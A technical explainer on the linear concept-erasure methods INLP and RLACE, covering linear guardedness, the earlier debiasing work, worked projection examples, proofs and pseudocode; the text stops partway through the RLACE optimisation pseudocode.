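# Iterative nullspace projection and relaxed adversarial linear concept erasure

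## What does it mean to erase a concept from a representation?

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal vectors so that a chosen property, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, can no longer be read from them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) both do this with a linear map, without retraining the network. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLACE, which fixes in advance how many dimensions to delete and searches for the best ones by training a projection against a classifier that tries to predict the property. Researchers use such methods to keep a classifier from acting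 on an attribute like gender, and to find out what a language model relies on by deleting a property and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

### Vectors, classifiers and projections

A language model encodes each word, sentence or token (a word or part of one) as a vector, a list of numbers called its representation. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and the difference between two vectors is often meaningful too. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen".

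A linear classifier has one weight for each coordinate of the vector x. It computes w·x + b, the weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and predicts one class if this sum is positive and the other if it is negative. A probe is a classifier trained to test whether representations encode a concept. Geometrically, the weights w are a direction, and the sum depends only on how far x extends along it. The vectors for which w·x = 0 form the classifier's nullspace, which is a line through the origin in two dimensions and a 299-dimensional subspace in 300. For a concept with several values, the classifier has one row of weights per value. These rows form a matrix W, and the nullspace is the set of all x for which Wx = 0.

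Along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the point (2, 1) has a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w from the point leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Multiplying the point by the matrix I − wwᵀ does the same in one step. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and wwᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of w. The matrix I − wwᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It sends (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), and it sends (5, 0), which used to score 3, to (3.2, −2.4), which scores 0. Every point scores 0 after this projection, so scores along w no longer distinguish (2, 1) from any other point.

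This map is an orthogonal projection, which means it sends each vector to the nearest point of a chosen subspace, here the nullspace of w. The point (2, 1) moves a distance of 2 to (0.8, −0.6), and every other point on the line is further away. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. The projected vector alone does not determine the original, because infinitely many points project to (0.8, −0.6).

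The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs fill, so the projection in the example has rank 1. The projection P = I − WᵀW deletes k directions from a D-dimensional space, where the rows of W are k mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and it has rank D − k. The term "rank" can be confusing in the literature because the "rank-1" RLACE projection of Ravfogel and colleagues deletes one dimension and keeps the rest, so its matrix has rank D − 1.

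### Linear guardedness

Deleting w stops one classifier from predicting the concept, but another with different weights may still predict it, since many directions in a large space can contain information about it. The goal is therefore linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than one that ignores the representation.

For accuracy, the yardstick is the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label. If 70 of every 100 biographies in a dataset describe women, then answering "woman" each time scores 70%, and a probe with 70% accuracy has found nothing. The same 70% on an evenly split dataset would be a sizeable leak. The INLP paper defines guardedness in this way. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use the loss instead, the penalty that training minimises: no linear predictor may achieve a lower expected loss than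 the best constant answer, for any convex loss. (They prove that this holds exactly when all classes have the same average representation.)

The two definitions can disagree, and guarding a label against linear classifiers need not remove all information about it. An example shows both. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes data in four clusters, one per quadrant of the plane. Suppose the clusters are equal in size, with label A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and label B at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both labels average to (0, 0), and logistic regression can do no better than predict 50% everywhere, so the label is guarded under the loss definition. Yet a line that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) classifies three of the four clusters correctly, which is 75% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. A nonlinear rule, the sign of the product of the two coordinates,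 gives the correct label every time.

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable carries about another, is at its maximum in this example. But V-information, a restricted version that counts only what classifiers from a given family can extract, falls to zero. Linear guardedness applies only to linear classifiers and doesn't limit what a small neural network could recover.

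Guardedness holds on the sample used to fit the eraser but does not automatically carry over to new examples, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. It also may not hold within a subgroup. For example, a set of biographies may be guarded for gender as a whole while a classifier can still pick out the women among the nurses.

Erasing a concept means making it unreadable while changing everything else as little as possible. Mapping every vector to zero would make the concept unreadable, but it would also destroy all other information. The two aims conflict because removing a direction also removes any other information that varied along it. Authors measure this damage by how far the vectors move or by how well they still serve a main task, such as predicting a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues call orthogonal projection the least harmful linear way to remove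 what one classifier uses, which is correct if the vectors must be projected onto a fixed nullspace. Belrose and colleagues later observed that guardedness determines only which directions must be removed, not the subspace the vectors are projected onto, so a non-orthogonal projection can change the data less on average.

### Work before 2020

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, derived a gender direction from ten hand-picked word pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John. They used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News, which reproduce the analogy in the paper's title. The differences between the paired vectors were not parallel, but one principal component (the direction that captures the most variation) explained most of their variance, so they used this component as the gender direction. The method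 removes it from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and leaves it in words like "mother". A further step places both members of a pair such as grandmother and grandfather at equal distances from each neutral word.

After this treatment a neutral word has no component along the gender direction, so the bias is gone by the paper's own measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method mostly hid the bias. They clustered the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' gender bias for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and for 92.5% after. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy after debiasing, down from 98.25%. Gender remains predictable because most pairs of words keep their old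 similarity when one shared direction is removed. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Linear guardedness only guarantees that linear classifiers can't recover the concept, so these results from clustering and nonlinear classifiers do not alone show that removing hand-picked directions fails the linear test. But the INLP paper reports that it does fail, because a linear classifier still reached 80.7% after ten hand-picked gender directions were removed from a different set of word vectors.

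Adversarial training changes the encoder instead of picking directions. A network has an encoder that produces representations, a classifier for the main task, and an adversary trained to predict the protected attribute from the same representations. Training updates the encoder to improve the classifier's predictions and worsen the adversary's. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on tweets, with data balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The adversary ended up near 50%, as it would if the attribute had been removed. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output.

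| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed a fair part of the information about race but very little about gender or age. The adversary's score did not show how much information remained, because it measures the failure of one classifier while the encoder is still changing. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier for race in the sentiment setting did even better, at 59.7%.

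INLP learns its directions from labelled data, as adversarial training does, and removes them with a fixed projection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. RLACE returns to the adversarial game but keeps the representations fixed and restricts both players to linear operations.

### Why aim at what a probe can read?

Many "unlearning" methods train a model to stop giving an answer, but the knowledge often survives inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked models treated with three such methods what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. All three gave a wrong year, but a decoder trained on the models' hidden states at layer 28 produced the correct one, 2005, each time. A language model's last layer can be insensitive to some direction in the hidden state. Information along that direction then doesn't affect the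 output, but it remains available to anyone with access to the weights. Brief fine-tuning can also bring back lost knowledge, and 75 steps on a few of the "forgotten" examples restored much of it.

Information theory supports targeting the representation, because a network's output cannot contain more information about a concept than the hidden states from which the network computes it. If the hidden states hold none, no later layer can use any. Belrose and colleagues argue similarly that if no classifier in some family can predict the concept better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers do not obviously meet that condition, since the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues answer that networks seem to store many features in linear subspaces, so linear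 erasure may still be largely effective.

A probe's accuracy is evidence of retained knowledge only when compared with a suitable baseline. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), several image classifiers had stopped recognising one of ten classes, with 0% accuracy on it at the output, but linear probes on their internal features recovered the class with 70% to 83% accuracy. Probes on a model retrained without that class also reached 45.1%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because features learned from the other classes help to recognise it. Reducing probe accuracy below that level would mean removing more than the model learned from the deleted examples.

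The information a probe can detect may also differ from the information a model uses. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a linear probe to distinguish passages that a small language model, Pythia-70M, had memorised from paraphrases it had not. They then projected the probe's direction out of the hidden states at one layer. The probe's advantage over a control fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. The deleted direction indicates whether a passage is memorised but does not encode its wording, so the experiment does not show whether deleting the directions that encode the wording would have stopped the recitation.

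## How does iterative nullspace projection work?

INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, computes the orthogonal projection onto the classifier's nullspace, and applies this projection to the data. It repeats these steps on the projected data until a new classifier cannot beat the majority baseline, or for a number of rounds that the user sets. The output is one d × d matrix P, where d is the number of coordinates in a representation. A single multiplication, Px, then erases the concept from a new vector x.

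### The loop

One round of projection is rarely enough, because several directions can each encode part of the concept. Ravfogel and Elazar report in *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)* that after they removed the first learned direction from word vectors, a new gender classifier still reached 86% accuracy.

An example with four points in the plane shows why one projection may not be enough. Suppose class A has examples at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and class B at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, has weights (1, 0) and labels all four points correctly. Projecting onto its nullspace sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves class A to (0, 0) and (0, 4), and class B to (0, 0) and (0, −4). A second SVM, trained on these points, has weights (0, 1). It separates (0,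 4) from (0, −4) but gives both points at the origin the same label, so its accuracy is 75%, against a baseline of 50%. Removing this direction too moves every point to the origin, where a third classifier can do no better than the baseline. Two rounds remove both dimensions of the plane, but in a 300-dimensional space they would leave 298.

In pseudocode, with one representation per row of X:

```
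Input:  X   training representations (m rows, d columns)
        z   concept labels
        n   maximum number of rounds

S ← d × d matrix of zeros
P ← d × d identity matrix
repeat up to n times:
    W ← weights of a linear classifier trained to predict z from XP
    if its accuracy on held-out data is no better than the majority baseline:
        leave the loop
    R ← orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of W
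    S ← S + R
    P ← orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of S
return P
```

The rows of W span the classifier's rowspace, which contains every direction that affects the classifier's scores. The nullspace contains every direction perpendicular to the rowspace. For a two-valued concept, W is a single vector w, and R is wwᵀ divided by the squared length of w. For a concept with more values, the rows of W are usually not perpendicular to one another, so the program first replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space.

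### Why later rounds do not undo earlier ones

When two projections are applied in a row, the second can partly undo the first. Take the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular. Deleting w₁ sends the point (2, 1) to (0, 1), and deleting w₂ then sends (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.36), so the first coordinate is no longer zero. Doing both projections a second time gives about (−0.17, 0.13), and each further repetition shrinks the point to 36% of its length. It reaches (0, 0), the one point where both scores are zero, only in the limit. More generally, *The vibrational spectrum of vitreous silica* (2026), a physics paper that needs the same construction, gives the projection onto the intersection of any two subspaces as the limit of (P₂P₁)ⁿ for large n.

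INLP avoids the problem if each new classifier is perpendicular to all earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this holds for a two-valued concept when training starts from zero weights and uses stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss. Stochastic gradient descent takes one example at a time and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example.

The proof starts from the data after the first projection, where every training vector x′ satisfies w₁·x′ = 0. The loss on an example depends on the new weights w₂ only through the score w₂·x′ (plus a constant). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to w₂ is αx′, where the number α is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. So each training step adds a multiple of some projected vector to the weights. Since the weights started at zero, after any number of steps

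w₂ = c₁x′₁ + c₂x′₂ + … + cₘx′ₘ

for some numbers c₁ to cₘ. Taking the product with w₁ gives

w₁·w₂ = c₁(w₁·x′₁) + c₂(w₁·x′₂) + … + cₘ(w₁·x′ₘ) = 0,

because every term in brackets is zero. A third classifier trains on vectors that are perpendicular to both w₁ and w₂, so it is perpendicular to both, and the argument continues in this way for every later round.

If w₂ started with a component along w₁, training would never change that component, because the projected data is zero in that direction. The component would not affect predictions on the projected data, but it would tilt the nullspace. Plain gradient descent keeps w₂ in the space that the examples span, because each step only adds multiples of the examples. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, can move w₂ out of that space. The calculation above holds after every step even without convexity, but convexity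 means that training moves towards a true minimum of the loss and does not get stuck elsewhere.

Even with a convex loss, the minimum may not be unique, because adding any multiple of w₁ to w₂ doesn't change the predictions on the projected data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that removing the zeroed dimensions, rather than just setting them to zero, would allow a different proof through the representer theorem, which expresses the best weights as a weighted sum of the inputs. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss, also ensures that w₂ has no component along w₁ at the minimum, wherever training starts. Such a component would make the weights longer without improving any prediction.

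Three properties of the final matrix follow. Write R₁ and R₂ for the projections onto the directions w₁ and w₂, so that P₁ = I − R₁ and P₂ = I − R₂. The product R₁R₂ contains the factor w₁·w₂ and is therefore zero, as is R₂R₁. Then

P₁P₂ = I − R₁ − R₂ + R₁R₂ = I − R₁ − R₂,

and multiplying in the other order gives the same result, so the projections commute. Applying the product twice is the same as applying it once, because (P₂P₁)(P₂P₁) = P₂P₂P₁P₁ = P₂P₁, which makes the product a projection too. Finally, P₂P₁x lies in the nullspace of w₂, since P₂ acts last. It equals P₁P₂x, so it also lies in the nullspace of w₁. A vector that was already in both nullspaces stays where it is. The product therefore projects onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, and by induction n rounds project onto the intersection of all n.

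Ravfogel and colleagues prove only the two-class case, but the argument also works for more than two. The gradient for each row of the weight matrix W is again a multiple of the example, so every row of a later classifier is perpendicular to every row of an earlier one. Rows of the same classifier can be at any angle to each other.

### Adding rowspaces instead of multiplying projections

By this proof, the program could simply multiply the projections together, round after round. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that doing so accumulates numerical errors. Each product inherits the rounding errors of the products before it, and a solver that stops slightly early returns weights that are only approximately perpendicular to the earlier ones. Their implementation instead uses a formula that the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel published in 2015:

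N(w₁) ∩ … ∩ N(wₙ) = N(R₁ + … + Rₙ).

Here N stands for the nullspace, and each R is the projection onto one classifier's rowspace. The formula replaces the intersection of many nullspaces with the nullspace of a single matrix, S = R₁ + … + Rₙ.

One direction of the equality is immediate, because if every R sends a vector to zero, so does their sum. For the converse, suppose that Sx = 0. Then xᵀSx = 0. For any orthogonal projection R, xᵀRx is the squared length of Rx, so xᵀSx is a sum of squared lengths and is zero only if every Rx is zero. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) proves the case of two subspaces as a lemma, using the average of the projections instead of their sum.

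After each round, the program adds the newest R to S, finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the rowspace of S, and builds P, the projection that removes those directions. It then applies P to the original data rather than to the previous round's output, so errors in the projected data do not build up. P is an orthogonal projection onto the intersection of the nullspaces even when the conditions of the proof fail, for example because the loss is not convex or the weights did not start at zero.

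When all the rowspaces are perpendicular to each other, S is itself a projection and P is I − S. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) lists this standard result for two subspaces. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which applied INLP to models of logical inference between sentences, uses this shorter form. If the rowspaces are not perpendicular, it can give the wrong answer. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), I − S sends the point (2, 1) to (−1.2, −0.6). Ben-Israel's formula correctly sends it to (0, 0), the only point in the plane perpendicular to both directions.

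### How many dimensions does a round remove?

For a binary concept, each classifier is a single vector, so each round removes one dimension. If the data originally spanned r dimensions, it spans at least r − n after n rounds.

A classifier for k classes has k rows, so one round can remove up to k dimensions, depending on how the classifier handles multiple classes. One common scheme trains a separate classifier for each class against all the rest, which usually gives k independent rows. Softmax regression trains all the rows together and turns their scores into probabilities that add up to one. It removes at most k − 1 dimensions when training starts from zero, because the gradients for the k rows always sum to zero and the last row is therefore determined by the others.

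In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the language model BERT. They state that each round lowers the rank of the data by the number of labels. For a property with 41 labels, they list 820 directions, or 20 rounds of 41. But their BERT vectors have only 768 coordinates, so the number of labels times the number of rounds is an upper limit on the dimensions removed, and late rounds must have removed fewer than 41 new dimensions. For one property with two labels, they list 35 directions, an odd number that fits one direction per round rather than two.

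### Training each round within one class

Guarding a concept over a whole dataset can leave it predictable within a group. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. This coordinate predicts gender perfectly among nurses, but it is useless for predicting gender over the whole dataset, so a classifier trained on everyone will not use it and INLP will not delete it.

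Ravfogel and colleagues therefore use a variant in their experiments on classifiers. In each round, they randomly pick one main-task class, such as a profession, and train the gender classifier only on examples in that class. If they picked nurses, they would find the coordinate above and delete it. The projection still applies to all examples, so a direction learned from nurses is also removed from the representations of surgeons. Their experiment with BERT used 28 professions and 300 rounds, or about 11 classifiers per profession on average.

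The variant has a different target from the basic algorithm, and reaching it does not guarantee linear guardedness over the whole dataset. If most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, a classifier trained on everyone can still predict gender from the features that encode profession, even when gender cannot be predicted within each profession. This may be acceptable for a profession classifier, since fairness measures often compare people with the same true profession. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the classifier to recognise female nurses as nurses as often as it recognises male ones.

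In this variant, the majority baseline also changes from round to round because the share of women differs between professions. A stopping rule therefore has to compare each classifier with the baseline for its own profession.

### Placing the projection inside a classifier

In most neural classifiers, the encoder feeds a final linear layer, which computes one score per class. Ravfogel and colleagues first train the whole network on the main task, then run INLP on the encoder's outputs and insert the resulting projection P between the encoder and the final layer. The final layer learned its weights on unprojected vectors, so it may now do worse. To correct for this, they freeze the encoder and retrain only the final layer on the projected vectors.

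The projection goes before the last layer so that everything after it is linear. A final layer with weights V computes V(Px), so each of its scores is a linear function of a guarded vector. Retraining V cannot bring back the deleted components, because the projection has no inverse. The guarantee would not hold if a nonlinear layer followed the projection, and Ravfogel and Elazar leave it to the user to avoid this. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) likewise specify in their code repository, *nullspace projection*, that the released BERT projection goes after the model's twelfth and last layer and that the linear layer after it needs retraining.

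The finished classifier needs no extra layer, because V(Px) = (VP)x and the user can store the product VP as the new weights. Comparing VP with V also shows what the projection changed. When the input is a list of word counts, each weight corresponds to one word. In Ravfogel and colleagues' profession classifier, the words whose weights changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". Some other words with large changes, including "specializes" and "practices", have no obvious connection with gender, and the researchers suggest that accidental correlations in the data may be the reason.

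Ravfogel and colleagues call the result fair because the final layer does not use the protected attribute. They say that this kind of fairness does not in general imply other kinds, such as equal opportunity, but tends to correlate with them.

Studies of what information a model relies on use the same projection without the retraining. Elazar and colleagues delete a property from BERT's representations and pass the result to the original word-prediction layer. They want to know how the existing model behaves without the property, and a retrained layer could hide the effect of the deletion by learning to use other information.

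### Related procedures

Partial least squares, an older regression method, also finds directions related to a label one at a time. Each of its directions maximises the covariance between the data and the label, whereas INLP uses the weights of a classifier trained with whatever loss the user chooses. For a binary label, the direction of greatest covariance joins the means of the two classes. In the four-point example above, the means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so partial least squares would start with (1, 2), whereas the SVM gave (1, 0).

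Partial least squares also has the opposite purpose: it keeps its directions as a compact summary of what predicts the label, while INLP removes the directions it finds. Ravfogel and Elazar point out that INLP can produce such a summary too. Keeping only the removed directions gives a small space that holds what the classifiers found about the concept, such as a "gender subspace" of BERT.

An earlier privacy method resembles INLP in its algebra but starts from the other classifier. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Cleaning the Null Space*, delete the directions that the main-task predictor ignores, on the reasoning that these cannot help the main task but may reveal something confidential. In a short companion paper, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing the Privacy of Predictors*, give an example with two features, where the desired value is x₁ − x₂ and the confidential value is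 x₁ + 2x₂. The desired value does not change along the direction (1, 1), so they delete that direction. INLP would delete (1, 2), the direction of the confidential value. (It can handle numerical concepts by training a linear regression in place of a classifier.)

| Original point | Desired value | Confidential value | After deleting (1, 1), as Xu and colleagues do | After deleting (1, 2), as one INLP round would |
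|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 5 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 8 | (1, −1) | (2.4, −1.2) |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 7 | (2, −2) | (3.6, −1.8) |

After Xu and colleagues' cleaning, x₁ − x₂ is still 2, 2 and 4. The first two points are now identical although their confidential values are 5 and 8, so nobody can compute those values exactly from the cleaned data. After the INLP round, x₁ + 2x₂ is 0 for every point, but x₁ − x₂ has changed to 3, 3.6 and 5.4. Xu and colleagues' method protects the main task and removes only as much confidential information as that allows. As Ravfogel and colleagues observe, it therefore leaves in place any protected attribute that the main-task predictor uses, which is the case that matters for fairness.

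Xu and colleagues also tested an adversary who knows the method, applies it to some training data and learns to predict the confidential labels from the result. They counted a case as completely private if the adversary's error was larger than that of a prediction from the average feature vector. On a dataset of images with one desired label and five confidential ones, a version of the method that allows a small loss on the main task made 81.8% of test cases completely private against an ordinary predictor, but only 51.0% against the retrained adversary. INLP includes this kind of attack in the algorithm, because every round trains a new classifier on already projected data.

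*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to nonlinear classifiers. Its method moves each representation onto the boundary where a neural classifier scores the classes equally, then trains a new classifier and repeats. With a linear classifier, the method is equivalent to INLP.

### What the user has to choose

INLP starts with labelled data, and the labels define the concept. For word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" along the direction between those two words, and added 7,500 neutral ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted a direction of this kind, but INLP uses it only to assign the labels.

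Iterative nullspace projection can use any linear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues used logistic regression for word counts and linear SVMs for word vectors and BERT. The strength of the regularisation, the penalty on large weights, affects which direction each round removes. With a heavy penalty, the weight vector of a logistic regression points nearly along the line joining the class means. With almost no penalty and linearly separable classes, the weights depend mainly on the few examples nearest the boundary, as in an SVM.

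The most important choice is the number of rounds. The published algorithm takes it as an input, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the number they used in one experiment as somewhat arbitrary. They present the number of rounds as a way to trade main-task accuracy for a smaller gap in the classifier's performance between two groups. The INLP function in *bias_mitigators*, part of the AllenNLP language-processing library, runs 35 rounds by default. Elazar and colleagues stop once a classifier comes within one percentage point of the majority baseline on held-out data. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, the rounds continue until the classifiers consistently score at the baseline.

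A stopping rule based on accuracy should use held-out examples. When a representation has more coordinates than there are training examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so training accuracy stays high long after the useful information has gone. Accuracy is also a poor measure of weak signals when one label dominates. If 86% of words are not part of a name, a classifier may do best by predicting "not a name" every time, even though its scores are somewhat higher for names. The loop would then stop with the concept guarded under the accuracy definition but not the loss definition.

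## How does relaxed adversarial concept erasure work?

With RLACE, the user sets the number of dimensions to remove, k, in advance, whereas with INLP the user chooses a number of rounds and finds out afterwards how many dimensions it removed. RLACE searches for the k-dimensional subspace whose removal leaves the best linear classifier of the concept with the highest loss. Ravfogel and colleagues write this search as a game between a linear classifier that predicts the concept and an orthogonal projection that deletes k dimensions. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the loss and the projection to raise it.

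### The game

For representations x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, the game is

max over P, min over θ, of ℓ(y₁, θᵀPx₁) + … + ℓ(yₘ, θᵀPxₘ).

Here θ is the classifier's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, and P ranges over all orthogonal projections that delete k of the D dimensions. The inner minimum is the loss of the best linear classifier on the projected data, and the outer maximum selects the projection for which that loss is highest. The classifier's score depends on x only through Px, so the deleted components do not affect it.

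No projection can raise the classifier's minimum loss above that of the best constant prediction, because setting θ to zero gives a classifier that ignores the representation. (The formula omits the classifier's constant term, but the same holds with it.) A projection that reaches this limit achieves linear guardedness under the loss definition.

The order of "max" and "min" matters. In the order above, the projection comes first and the classifier is the best one for that projection, which matches the goal that no linear classifier should succeed. The first version of the RLACE paper reversed this order, as does *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), which restates the game for k = 1 and extends the approach to nonlinear classifiers. In the reversed order, θ comes first, and the projection can always delete the direction θ. No θ can then guarantee a loss below the ceiling, so θ = 0 is as good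 as any other. With θ = 0, every projection gives the same loss, so the reversed formula does not single out a useful projection.

INLP solves only the inner half of the game. It finds the best θ for the current data and deletes that direction, without accounting for how well the next classifier will do. In the INLP example, class A contained the points (1, 0) and (1, 4), and class B contained (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). INLP's first round deleted only the first coordinate, so a new classifier could still use the second to label three of the four points correctly.

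Deleting the direction (1, 2) instead removes the concept in one step. Only the component along (2, −1) remains, and it is proportional to 2x₁ − x₂. This quantity is 2 for one point in each class and −2 for the other, so the classes coincide and every classifier scores 50%.

Ravfogel and colleagues' game always has a solution if the weights θ come from a closed and bounded set. They note that finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. For some losses, however, the solution has an exact formula.

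### Exact solutions

For linear regression, the loss is the squared difference between the label and the score. Let X be the matrix with one representation per row, and y the vector of labels. The total loss is

‖y − XPθ‖² = ‖y‖² − 2θᵀPXᵀy + ‖XPθ‖².

The ceiling is ‖y‖², the loss at θ = 0. Now suppose that P deletes the direction of the vector Xᵀy. Then PXᵀy = 0, the middle term vanishes for every θ, and the loss is ‖y‖² plus a number that cannot be negative. The best the regression can do is ‖y‖², so this projection reaches the ceiling. It is

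P = I − (Xᵀy)(Xᵀy)ᵀ / ‖Xᵀy‖².

The vector Xᵀy is the sum of all representations, each multiplied by its label. If the data are centred, so that every coordinate averages to zero, this vector is proportional to the covariance between the coordinates and the label. Removing this one direction is therefore enough to prevent linear regression from predicting a single numerical label from the representations, however many dimensions they have.

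In the four-point example, with labels 1 for class A and −1 for class B, Xᵀy is (4, 8), which points along (1, 2). INLP with linear regression instead deletes the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which here is (1, 0), the same direction that the SVM found. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for correlations between the coordinates, which helps prediction but makes the deletion less effective. The two directions agree when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Ravfogel and colleagues use this comparison to prove that INLP is not optimal for linear regression: INLP eventually prevents the regression from working, but it may remove more dimensions than necessary.

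The second exact solution is for objectives that are Rayleigh quotients, uᵀAu / uᵀu, where A is a symmetric matrix and u is a direction. Principal component analysis, canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares all lead to objectives of this kind. In partial least squares, for example, the predictor maximises the quotient to find the direction of greatest covariance with the label, and the projection has to make that maximum small.

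The solution uses the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches without turning, and their eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches them. The eigenvalues are ordered from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. If the projection deletes the first k eigenvectors, the largest quotient the predictor can still reach is λₖ₊₁. Deleting any other k dimensions can't lower this maximum. Any projection that deletes k dimensions keeps a subspace of dimension D − k, and the first k + 1 eigenvectors span a subspace of dimension k + 1. These dimensions add up to D + 1, one more than the whole space has, so the two subspaces must share at least one direction, and along it the quotient is at least λₖ₊₁.

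INLP is optimal here too. Its first predictor is the top eigenvector, and each later round finds the next one, so k rounds delete the span of the top k eigenvectors, which is the optimal subspace. Partial least squares is especially simple because its matrix, A = XᵀyyᵀX, has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is Xᵀy, the direction that also solves the game for linear regression.

The published formulas for this case contain a mistake. They order the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and have the predictor minimise the quotient, so they delete the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. This is correct for a minimising predictor, but for partial least squares it deletes directions that have no covariance with the label. In the four-point example, it would delete (2, −1) and keep (1, 2). Ravfogel and colleagues' proof that INLP is optimal uses the eigenvector with the largest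 eigenvalue, so they evidently intended the version given above.

| Direction deleted from the four points | Method | Smallest squared error afterwards | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | One round of INLP with linear regression | 2 | 75% |
| (1, 2) | Exact solution of the game | 4 (the ceiling) | 50% |
| (2, −1) | Partial least squares formula as published | 1.56 | 100% |

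Ravfogel and colleagues name a 2019 study by Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti as the closest earlier work. It also solves an adversarial game for linear regression, but with an arbitrary linear map instead of an orthogonal projection. A projection is less flexible, but it limits how much the data can change.

### From projections to the Fantope

For classification losses such as that of logistic regression, Ravfogel and colleagues give no formula for P and search for it with gradient steps. (For a two-valued concept, an exact solution is to delete the direction that joins the class means.) Gradient steps are awkward because a small change to a projection usually produces a matrix that is not a projection. In the plane, for example, the average of the projections onto the two axes is ½I, which is not a projection because applying it twice gives ¼I.

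RLACE therefore allows all weighted averages of orthogonal projections of a given rank during the search, which is the "relaxation" in the method's name. These averages form the Fantope, the convex hull of the projections. It contains every symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to that rank. A projection either keeps each of its eigenvectors unchanged (eigenvalue 1) or removes it (eigenvalue 0), but other matrices in the Fantope can also shrink a direction, for instance to a quarter of its length.

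The trace of a projection matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, equals the number of dimensions the matrix keeps. A projection P that deletes k of D dimensions therefore has trace D − k, and I − P, which projects onto the removed subspace, has trace k. The paper defines P as the matrix that keeps D − k dimensions but gives the trace of its Fantope as k. An implementation that followed this formula literally would keep only k dimensions, so for 300-dimensional vectors and k = 1, it would delete 299.

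Either convention works if the program uses it consistently, because subtracting a matrix from I maps one Fantope onto the other and preserves distances. Ravfogel and colleagues report that in a run on word vectors with k = 6, the top six eigenvalues were close to 1 and the rest close to 0, which indicates that their program optimises the matrix of the removed subspace. Here P is always the matrix of the kept subspace, with trace D − k.

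### The optimisation procedure

The algorithm repeats three steps. It moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, moves P a little in the direction that raises it, and then replaces P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

```
Input:  X   training representations (m rows, D columns)
        y   concept labels
        k   number of dimensions to remove
        T   number of steps
        α   step size

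θ ← starting weights
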